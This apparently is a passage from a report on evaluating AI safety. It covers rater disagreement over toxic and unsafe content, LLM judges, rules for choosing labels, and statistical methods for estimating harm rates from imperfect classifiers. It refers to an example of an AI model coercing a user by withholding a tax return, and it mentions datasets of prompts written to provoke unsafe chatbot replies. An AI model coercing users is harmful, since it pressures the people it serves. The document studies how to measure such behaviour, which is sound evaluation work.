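For comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, r was 0.291, so p is 0.176. If 6 raters out of 10 call such a comment toxic, the share who would usually call it toxic is

(0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 0.65

Removing the slips makes the majority a little larger, but about a third of the raters still disagree with it.

The average slip rate across the whole dataset was 12%. Correcting for slips raises the perfect classifier's score from 0.697 to 0.734, so slips account for only about an eighth of the original shortfall from 1.0. A second method, which estimates slips from patterns across raters instead of repeated ratings, gives a share of just over a third, so by either estimate most of the disagreement is real and not caused by slips.

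Repeated ratings can't catch every error. A rater who misunderstands the instructions in the same way each time appears to sincerely disagree with the others, and one who is torn looks careless because their ratings change.

### Beliefs and identities

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) studied which raters disagree with each other. In one study, 641 people in the United States rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. In another, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post.

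Raters' beliefs predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts fairly well. In the first study, the higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found these posts (a correlation of −0.57). Conservatives also rated the posts as less racist than liberals did. The rater's race made less difference. Black raters gave the posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59. The link with racist beliefs was weaker in the second study but in the same direction.

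The pattern reversed for harmless posts in African American English. In the second study, conservative raters found these posts more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. A pool of raters with one political outlook could therefore produce labels that are too lenient on one kind of post and too harsh on another.

Sap and colleagues then compared Perspective's toxicity scores with the racism ratings in the second study. For anti-Black posts, the correlation was 0.29 with raters who scored high in racist beliefs and 0.17 with those who scored low. This is suggestive at best, because the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), both correlations are low, and the researchers call the analysis a pilot. A correlation also compares only the order of the posts, so it can't show that Perspective is as lenient as the raters who scored high in racist beliefs.

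### Chatbot conversations

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of a chatbot's replies in conversations where the user was trying to provoke an unsafe answer. For the smaller of their two sets, they recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for a balance of age and ethnic groups, and had all of them rate all 350 conversations. They dropped 19 people for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation, whereas most datasets have three to five.

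Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a single "yes" counted as an "unsafe" rating from that rater. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Latine raters agreed with each other significantly more than other ethnic groups did, on a measure that corrects for chance agreement. On a simpler measure, the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least.

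In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) used these ratings to test 11 LLM judges. They repeatedly drew three human ratings for each conversation and replaced one with the judge's. A judge passed if this raised disagreement by no more than 10%. With their best prompts, four judges passed on the whole pool of raters: Gemma-3-12B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. When the researchers repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, only Gemma passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latine raters.

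That failure may partly reflect how much Latine raters agree with each other, because a judge that departs from a clear shared view lowers agreement more. Gemma's success is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the whole pool of raters had little shared judgement for it to match. Their agreement was only 0.20 (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using their test.

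In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) gave three language models prompts based on the same dataset, each with a description of a person's demographics. The models' safety ratings varied little with the description. The researchers didn't compare these ratings with those of real people, so the small variation could mean that the models are fair or that they ignore real differences.

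### Young people

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, looked for messages that young people find toxic but adults don't. They asked 66 people in China, aged 13 to 21, to contribute toxic messages they had received online. They kept the 1,794 messages that three adult researchers judged non-toxic. The participants also labelled texts from public datasets that adults had marked as non-toxic.

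The researchers then tested how well classifiers predicted the young people's labels. Perspective matched them 44% of the time. With a plain prompt, five language models ranged from 50% for Llama 3.1 to 64% for GLM-4, with GPT-4o at 61%. The reported figures imply that the young people had called about 57% of the test texts toxic. A classifier that agreed perfectly with the adults would therefore score 43%, about the same as Perspective, and one that called every text toxic would score 57%. Only GPT-4o and GLM-4 clearly beat the 57% baseline. GPT-4o mostly missed short, indirect criticism, such as a sarcastic remark about how hard someone had worked.

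These results probably overstate the gap between generations. If researchers select texts that one group of adults called non-toxic, any new rater will call some of them toxic, and the study had no new group of adults rate the same texts for comparison. Also, over half the participants were 19 or older.

### Five rules for choosing a label

The choice of rule matters most when a comment offends a minority of raters who have something in common. Suppose a comment insults a group that makes up 10% of raters, and 80% of that group call it toxic, compared with 20% of everyone else. The overall share of raters who call it toxic is then 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.26.

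| Rule | Result for this comment |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Non-toxic |
| Share of raters who object | 0.26 |
| Jury with half its seats for the group | 0.50 |
| Raters from the targeted group only | 0.80 |
| Written policy | Depends on whether the policy covers the insult |

Majority vote is simple, but in toxicity rating it discards the view of most of the people insulted. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) suspect that this is why Perspective gives low scores to some manipulative and prejudiced remarks. They wrote 250 test sentences, including a blackmailer's offer to keep a secret "as long as you do what I tell you", which Perspective scored at 11.6%. They also assigned the test's "human" scores themselves, so their evidence doesn't settle whether majority vote is the cause. Most people might well call the blackmailer's sentence toxic, in which case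 the low score is an ordinary classifier error.

Predicting the share of raters who object, often called a soft label, preserves the difference between a 5 to 0 vote and a 3 to 2 vote. Encoders trained on raters' votes already do this. But a share based on five raters is imprecise. If the true share is 60%, the standard error is 22 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 104 raters. A soft label of 0.26 also doesn't show whether the objectors are scattered at random or are mostly the people insulted. And a developer who has to block a response or let it through still needs a threshold, and so must still decide whose judgement counts. As a partial solution, Pavlopoulos and Likas (2024) suggest training the classifier with an extra class for texts that polarise raters. A developer could send those texts to a person.

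*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide whose views count. The system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would rate a new comment. The developer specifies a jury, such as six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system draws raters who fit, predicts their ratings and averages them, then repeats this with other raters and reports the median result. When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries for a toxicity classifier, their choices changed 14% of its decisions. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

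A jury makes the choice of raters visible, which is an advantage over a majority vote among whoever signed up. But the jurors never see the comment, and a developer could keep adjusting the jury until it gives a convenient answer. Demographic group is also only a rough predictor of opinion. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that adjusting a classifier's threshold to each person improved accuracy by 86%, compared with 22% for adjusting it to each demographic group. Modelling individuals, as jury learning does, therefore seems sensible, but choosing jurors by demographic group captures only part of the disagreement.

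Telling an LLM judge whose view to take is a cheaper substitute for collecting ratings from that group. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of generated images, set up a separate judge for each of 30 demographic groups. In the youth study, telling the models that the audience was young raised the accuracy of four of the five by 0.6 to 7.9 percentage points. Adding details such as the rater's age and gender helped more, as did further training on young people's labels, which raised GLM-4's accuracy to 73%. A group's real ratings seem hard to replace with a description of the group.

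The people targeted might deserve priority because they bear the harm and may recognise insults that others miss. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, though, a panel of Black raters would have judged the anti-Black posts only slightly more offensive than a panel of white raters would have. These posts were few and mostly blatant, so the gap might be wider for subtler ones. People in a targeted group also disagree among themselves, and many toxic responses, such as a general insult to the user, target no particular group.

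Under a written policy, raters judge whether a response breaks a rule rather than whether it offends them. Companies that have to apply one standard to millions of responses need something like this, and outsiders can read and criticise the policy. The resulting labels can differ a great deal from what the public thinks. In-house safety experts also labelled the 350 chatbot conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%.

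Raters still disagree when they have a policy to follow. Gordon and colleagues cite one study in which giving raters a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement, and another in which expert moderators of a Reddit forum disagreed on 29% of removed posts. A policy also gives its writer's judgement more weight than any rater's.

For filtering, a written policy seems the best of the five, as long as the people it is meant to protect help write it. For measuring how a model's responses affect people, soft labels are better, with separate figures for any group the responses often target. An evaluator who keeps the individual ratings can apply several rules to the same data. Readers need to know if one model looks safer than another under majority vote but not under the targeted group's ratings.

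### The person who receives the threat

With coercion, the person addressed often knows things that an outside rater doesn't. The user in the tax example knows whether they have paid, whether they could file by hand, and what is in their inbox. A rater who sees only "I will leave the return as it is" may reasonably see no threat. This kind of disagreement comes mostly from a gap in information, whereas many disagreements about toxicity come from different values.

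None of the studies above tests this directly. The nearest evidence is a small part of the youth study. The adult researchers judged 1,794 of the messages that participants had received to be non-toxic, but the participants labelled 42 of these as threats of violence. Outsiders can evidently miss what a recipient finds threatening. But the label doesn't require a demand, the adults were judging toxicity rather than threats, and nobody checked whether knowing the sender would have changed the adults' judgements.

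Repeated ratings wouldn't reveal this kind of error. An outside rater who doesn't know about the deadline will give the same wrong answer every time, which will be counted as a sincere difference of view. A better test would be to ask the person addressed for their judgement, then have outsiders rate the conversation twice, first without the background facts and then with them. If the outsiders move towards that person's answer, they were missing information; otherwise, the two sides disagree about what counts as coercion.

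The recipient's judgement shouldn't always decide the rating, either. Someone might feel threatened by an honest warning that the tax office will fine them. The recipient is the best judge of whether they believed the threat and what alternatives they had, but a written policy is a better guide to whether the assistant was entitled to make its demand, since raters can apply it in the same way to every user.

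## How can a harm rate be estimated with a classifier that errs?

Because a classifier makes mistakes, the share of responses it flags rarely equals the harm rate. An evaluator can use some human labels to estimate how large the errors are and correct the overall estimate, without improving the classifier.

### Correcting with known error rates

If a share h of a model's responses are harmful, the flags consist of the harmful responses that the classifier catches and the harmless ones that it flags wrongly:

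share flagged = h × recall + (1 − h) × false-positive rate

Solving this for h gives the Rogan–Gladen correction. It is simplest to write with specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate:

h = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For a classifier that flags 5% of responses, with a recall of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.97, the estimated harm rate is

h = (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.67 = 3.0%

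If the specificity is 0.96 instead, the estimate is 0.01 / 0.66, or 1.5%. At 0.95 it is zero, and at 0.94 it is negative. Recall matters much less because nearly all the responses are harmless. A recall of 0.60 gives an estimate of 3.5%, and 0.80 gives 2.6%.

The evaluator therefore needs to know the false-positive rate very precisely. If the classifier flags 3% of 500 responses that raters judged harmless, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from 1.5% to 4.5%. With those two values, the formula gives harm rates of 5.1% and 0.8%. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus half a percentage point takes about 4,500 harmless responses, and the harm rate could still be between 2.3% and 3.7%.

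The error rates also have to come from the same kind of responses as those being tested. A classifier might have a false-positive rate of 2% on a public benchmark but 4% on the responses of the model under test. If it flags 5% of the model's responses, using the benchmark rate would give a harm rate of 4.4% when the right answer is 1.5%.

Very small samples can produce absurd results. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives four examples in which an LLM judge checked a hate speech classifier that was wrong about 41% of tweets. Each example used a different random sample of 25 labelled tweets to estimate the judge's error rates. The estimated false-positive rates were 53%, 0%, 16% and 8%. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to the reported figures gives error rates for the classifier of −17%, 44%, 41% and 39%. The examples were chosen to show how statistical tests can disagree,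 so the first is probably unusual.

### Correcting with a random sample

In prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, the evaluator averages the classifier's flags over all the responses, has people label a random sample, and adds the sample's average human label minus its average flag. This doesn't require separate estimates of recall and specificity.

Say that a classifier flags 5.0% of 100,000 responses. In a random sample of 1,000, raters find 30 harmful responses (3.0%) and the classifier has flagged 52 (5.2%). The classifier's rate is 2.2 points too high in the sample, so the estimate is

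5.0% + (3.0% − 5.2%) = 2.8%

The interval depends on how often the classifier and the raters disagree. If the 52 flags include 21 of the 30 harmful responses, the classifier has missed 9 and wrongly flagged 31. The difference (human label minus flag) is then +1 for 9 responses, −1 for 31 and 0 for the other 960. Its average is −0.022 and its variance is 0.040 − 0.022² = 0.0395. The standard error is

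√(0.0395 / 1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 100,000) = 0.0063

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or 1.6% to 4.0%.

That is slightly wider than the interval from the 1,000 human labels alone, which runs from 1.9% to 4.1%. The classifier makes 40 mistakes in the sample, more than the number of harmful responses, so the correction adds more noise than it removes. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the classifier a weight, λ:

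estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (flagged overall − flagged in sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the classifier. PPI++ uses the λ that gives the smallest estimated variance, which is 0.39 here. Four methods give these results from the same 1,000 labels:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.0% | 1.9% to 4.1% |
| PPI | 2.8% | 1.6% to 4.0% |
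| PPI++ | 2.9% | 2.0% to 3.8% |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from the sample | 2.7% | 0.9% to 4.5% |

PPI++ has the narrowest interval, but it narrows the interval only as much as labelling about 350 more responses would. The gain depends on the correlation between the classifier's flags and the human labels. When the classifier has scored far more responses than people have labelled, the variance falls by a fraction roughly equal to the square of that correlation, which is 26% here.

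An evaluator can use the raw scores instead of the flags. The scores don't have to be calibrated, because the correction removes their average error. But the labelled responses must be a random sample of the ones the classifier scored. If raters label only flagged responses, they will never see the 9 harmful responses that the classifier missed in the sample.

### Testing whether a harm rate is below a limit

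Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether the harm rate is below a limit, such as 5%. Feng and colleagues designed a test for this that combines a small set of human labels with a large set of judge labels. With the numbers above, it works like this:

1. Estimate recall (0.70) and the false-positive rate (3.2%) from the human labels.
2. Convert the limit into a share of flagged responses. A model with a harm rate of exactly 5% would have 0.032 + (0.70 − 0.032) × 0.05 = 6.5% of its responses flagged.
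3. Subtract a margin for chance.
4. Pass the model if its flagged share is below the result.

The margin covers the uncertainty in the flagged share and in both error rates:

margin = 1.645 × √[c(1 − c)/N + L² × r(1 − r)/n₁ + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/n₀]

Here L is the limit, c is the converted limit, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. N is the number of judge labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses that people labelled (30 and 970). The margin is 1.1 points, so the model passes if the classifier flags less than 5.4% of its responses. The classifier flags 5.0%, so the model passes. With a limit of 4%, the cutoff would be 4.8% and the model would fail.

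The test is meant to give a model at or above the limit at most a 5% chance of passing. Feng and colleagues describe this as a guarantee for finite samples, but their theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the test may be less precise when failures are rare or there are very few human labels. The test also assumes that both sets are random samples of the same kind of responses and that the judge does better than chance. Picking the judge that looks best on the test's own labels makes a false pass more likely, so developers should use other labels to choose it.

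The test doesn't always improve on human labels alone. Feng and colleagues derive how good a judge has to be for the test to be more likely than human labels alone to pass a safe model. For a true harm rate of 3% and a limit of 5%, a judge with a recall of 0.70 fails their condition, however low its false-positive rate. A judge with a recall of 0.90 meets it only if its false-positive rate is below about 1.7%. Few of the classifiers in earlier sections are that good.

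The test was simulated 1,000 times per setting on three datasets. In two of them, Jigsaw's comments and a set of tweets, a failure was a mistake by a small model classifying toxicity or hate speech. Only the third, SafeRLHF, covered unsafe AI responses, and they all came from Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model. The test kept false passes near the intended 5%. When the judge was good, it passed acceptable models more often than a test using human labels alone, but PPI usually did better still. Unlike PPI, the test shows whether the judge's recall or its false-positive rate is the problem.

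### Constrained maximum likelihood

Rogan–Gladen gives a poor estimate of the harm rate when a small sample produces an implausible error rate for the classifier. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits this problem by estimating the harm rate, recall and false-positive rate together and restricting the last two to a plausible range.

The method finds the three values that make the observed counts most likely: the harm rate h, the probability r that the judge flags a harmful response, and the probability f that it flags a harmless one. For example, a response that is harmful and flagged has probability h × r, and one that is harmless and flagged has probability (1 − h) × f. For responses with only a judge label, the probability of a flag is the sum of these two. The method multiplies the probabilities of all the observations and searches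 for the values that make the product largest.

The ranges come from the same human labels. In the running example, the judge caught 21 of 30 harmful responses, so a 75% credible interval for recall is about 0.59 to 0.78. The interval for the false-positive rate is about 2.6% to 4.0%. Both ranges get narrower with more labels.

This makes the estimate less variable but can bias it if a range excludes the true value. When harm is rare, the false-positive rate matters most. At a harm rate of 3%, a mistake in the false-positive rate biases the result 32 times as much as an equal mistake in recall, according to the paper's formula for small errors.

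Shen and colleagues tested the method on some of the same data. On both Jigsaw's comments and SafeRLHF, it lowered the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Adding roughly 10% more labels would give a similar improvement. A second version groups responses by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates for each group. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 23% on Jigsaw's comments and by over 30% on SafeRLHF when there were few labels.

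Neither result shows that the method works for rare harms, and one of the researchers' simulations suggests that it may not. They set the true failure rate to 1% and gave the judge a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. With 25, 50 and 100 human labels, the average estimates were 2.0%, 2.1% and 1.8%. At 100 labels, the mean squared error was 0.006, or a typical error of about 8 percentage points. Counting the failures among 100 random labels would have a typical error of 1 point. The method's error is probably larger because 100 random labels have a 37% chance of including no failures, and without failures they provide no information about recall.

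### Estimating the worst responses

The mean of a model's scores can look fine while its worst responses are very bad. *QuEst* extends the idea behind PPI++ to measures such as the average score of the worst 25% of responses:

estimate = worst quarter in sample, reference scores + λ × (worst quarter overall, classifier scores − worst quarter in sample, classifier scores)

In a hypothetical example, people rate the severity of 200 responses from 0 to 1, and the 50 highest ratings average 0.62. The classifier's 50 highest scores for the same sample average 0.70, and the highest quarter of its scores for all 20,000 responses averages 0.68. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.62 + 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.70) = 0.61. The 50 responses that people rate most severe can differ from the 50 that the classifier scores highest.

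The method needs graded ratings to be useful. With yes-or-no labels and a harm rate of 3%, all the harmful responses fit within the worst quarter, so that quarter's average is always 0.03 / 0.25 = 0.12, which gives no information beyond the harm rate. Looking further into the tail also takes more labels, since the worst 5% of a 200-response sample is only ten responses.

Researchers tested eight chatbots with prompts written to provoke harmful responses. They combined a few toxicity scores from Llama 3.1 70B with 2,000 from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. For the chatbot they show in detail, this estimated the toxicity of the worst quarter of responses more accurately than the larger model's few scores alone. It also ranked the eight chatbots more accurately. The improvement was generally larger for chatbots on which the two scorers agreed more. But the researchers treated the larger model's scores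 as the true values, so the test shows how well the method predicts a better classifier's scores rather than human judgments.

### When the correction makes a comparison worse

The Rogan–Gladen correction can exaggerate a false difference between two models if the evaluator uses the same error rates for both. Take two models that each have a harm rate of 3%. The classifier's recall is 0.70 for both, but its false-positive rate is 2% for model A and 4% for model B. An evaluator who doesn't know this uses the average, 3%:

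| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0 |
| Share flagged | 4.0% | 6.0% | 1.9 points |
| "Corrected" harm rate | 1.6% | 4.4% | 2.9 points |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) Subtracting the same false-positive rate from both leaves the gap unchanged. Dividing by 0.67 (recall minus the false-positive rate) then makes the gap about 1.5 times as large.

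Yue and Vance found this problem in the false trend that Claude Haiku 5.5 had produced by over-flagging "you". The textbook correction divided Haiku's rise of 0.93 percentage points per reply level by about 0.46, which gave a rise of 2.02 points, even further from the fall of 0.12 points in the human labels. The division would have been right if Haiku had made the same errors at every reply level, because errors that stay the same across levels only shrink a trend.

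They also simulated the correction for 471 combinations of a labeler, a set of texts and a trend or other pattern, using 2,000 random human labels each time. A 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of simulations, but for 89% of the combinations, the corrected interval contained it in less than 90% of them. The correction moved the result further from the truth in 56% of the combinations where it could be computed.

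Recalibrating the individual scores and averaging them didn't solve the problem either. For most of the patterns tested, intervals from that method contained the true value 21% of the time with 250 human labels and 5% with 8,000. The extra labels made the intervals narrower but left them centred on the wrong value.

To compare models, an evaluator can instead apply PPI separately to each model, using a labeled random sample of its responses. This corrects for the classifier's actual errors on each model, but it requires more labels because those for model A can no longer be used to correct the estimate for model B.

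### Choosing which responses people label

Random sampling uses most of the labels on responses that almost everyone would call harmless. Yue and Vance's audit, Threadsafe, uses more of them on comments that could change the result. It first labels a pilot sample, which takes a tenth of the labels. It then fits a statistical model to these labels to predict the rest from the classifier's score, other classifiers' scores, and the comment's place in the discussion. The audit collects the remaining labels in four rounds and updates the model after each.

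The chance of selecting a comment follows a square-root rule:

chance of selection ∝ weight × √[p(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted probability that people will call the comment toxic, and the weight is how much the comment's label affects the result. In a trend, for example, comments at unusual depths have the most weight. In a harm rate, every response has the same weight, so selection depends only on p, and a response with p = 0.5 is about five times as likely to be selected as one with p = 0.01.

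The audit corrects for the uneven selection by dividing each labelled comment's prediction error by its chance of selection, then adding the results to the predicted total. The error on a comment with a 1 in 50 chance therefore counts 50 times. Since the chances are known and none is zero, the estimate of a harm rate or a trend is right on average even if the predictions are bad. Yue and Vance tested the method with scores that were random, constant or reversed. In the worst case for trends and similar measures, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% of the time.

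In simulations on comments that people had already labelled, 250 labels were too few to rule out Haiku's rising trend. With 1,000, the median margin was ±0.54 points, narrow enough to rule it out. Even 8,000 labels, with a margin of ±0.16, were too few to distinguish the true fall of 0.12 points from no trend. At 1,000 to 8,000 labels, Threadsafe's intervals for trends were typically 0.63 times as wide as those of PPI++, which selects comments at random. PPI++ would need about 2.5 times as many labels to produce intervals as narrow as Threadsafe's.

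### A procedure for a coercion rate near 0.5%

Coercion is probably rare in most assistants' responses, which makes its rate expensive to measure. If the true rate is 0.5%, simple random sampling gives these approximate margins:

| Random labels | Coercive responses expected | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | ±0.98 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | ±0.44 points |
| 3,060 | 15 | ±0.25 points |
| 19,100 | 96 | ±0.10 points |

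The formula behind the margins is unreliable in the first two rows because so few coercive responses are expected there. Showing only that a rate is below 0.5% can take fewer ratings. If raters find no coercion in about 600 random responses, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below that level. But a model with a true rate of 0.05% would have a 26% chance of producing at least one coercive response in 600 and so failing this test.

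An LLM judge can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose 500 of 100,000 responses are coercive. The judge gives 2,000 responses a high score, including 350 of the coercive ones, so the other 98,000 contain 150. Its recall is 0.70 and its false-positive rate is 1.7%. Rogan–Gladen would be unusable here because small errors in the measured false-positive rate change the estimate too much. The true harm rate is 0.5%, but measuring the false-positive rate as 1% would give an estimate of 1.4%, and measuring it as 2% would give zero. PPI++ with random labels would avoid this problem but would save only about 12% of the 3,060 labels. Sampling more heavily from the high-scoring responses saves more than half.

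An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Write the definition of coercion and decide how many raters will label each response and how to combine their answers. This fixes what the rate will mean.
2. Collect responses from the use that the rate should describe, keeping the whole conversation.
3. Score every response with a judge chosen on other data.
4. Divide the responses into high and low scores, and give each group a known chance of selection. Here the square-root rule suggests a chance about ten times as large for the high scores, such as 10% and 1%.
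5. Select at random within each group, and have raters label the responses without seeing the scores.
6. Divide the number of coercive responses found in each group by its chance of selection, and add the results.

This takes 200 labels from the high scores and 980 from the low ones. If raters find 36 coercive responses in the first group and 2 in the second, the estimated total is

36 / 0.10 + 2 / 0.01 = 360 + 200 = 560

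or 0.56% of the 100,000 responses. Without the division, the rate would seem to be 38 out of 1,180, or 3.2%. The expected margin for this design is about ±0.26 points, compared with ±0.40 for 1,180 labels chosen at random. Matching it with random labels would take about 2,800.

The low-scoring group is the weak point because each coercive response found there stands for 100 and adds 0.1 percentage points to the rate. The 980 labels also have a 22% chance of including none of the group's 150 coercive responses, which would make the estimate too low and the usual interval too narrow. Even when the labels include none, the group could contain up to about 300, so the evaluator should report that upper limit as well. A judge with better recall would leave fewer coercive responses in the low-scoring group. If it missed only 50 of the 500, the margin for the same number of labels would be about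 ±0.18 percentage points.

If a rater wrongly labels a low-scoring response "coercive", that also adds 0.1 points to the estimate, so several raters should judge every selected response. Getting second opinions only on the responses first called coercive would remove false alarms but not misses, which would push the estimate down.

To compare two models, the evaluator has to repeat the procedure for each. The margin of error for the difference is then about ±0.37 percentage points, so even with 2,360 labels the evaluator could not reliably distinguish a coercion rate of 0.5% from one of 0.8%.
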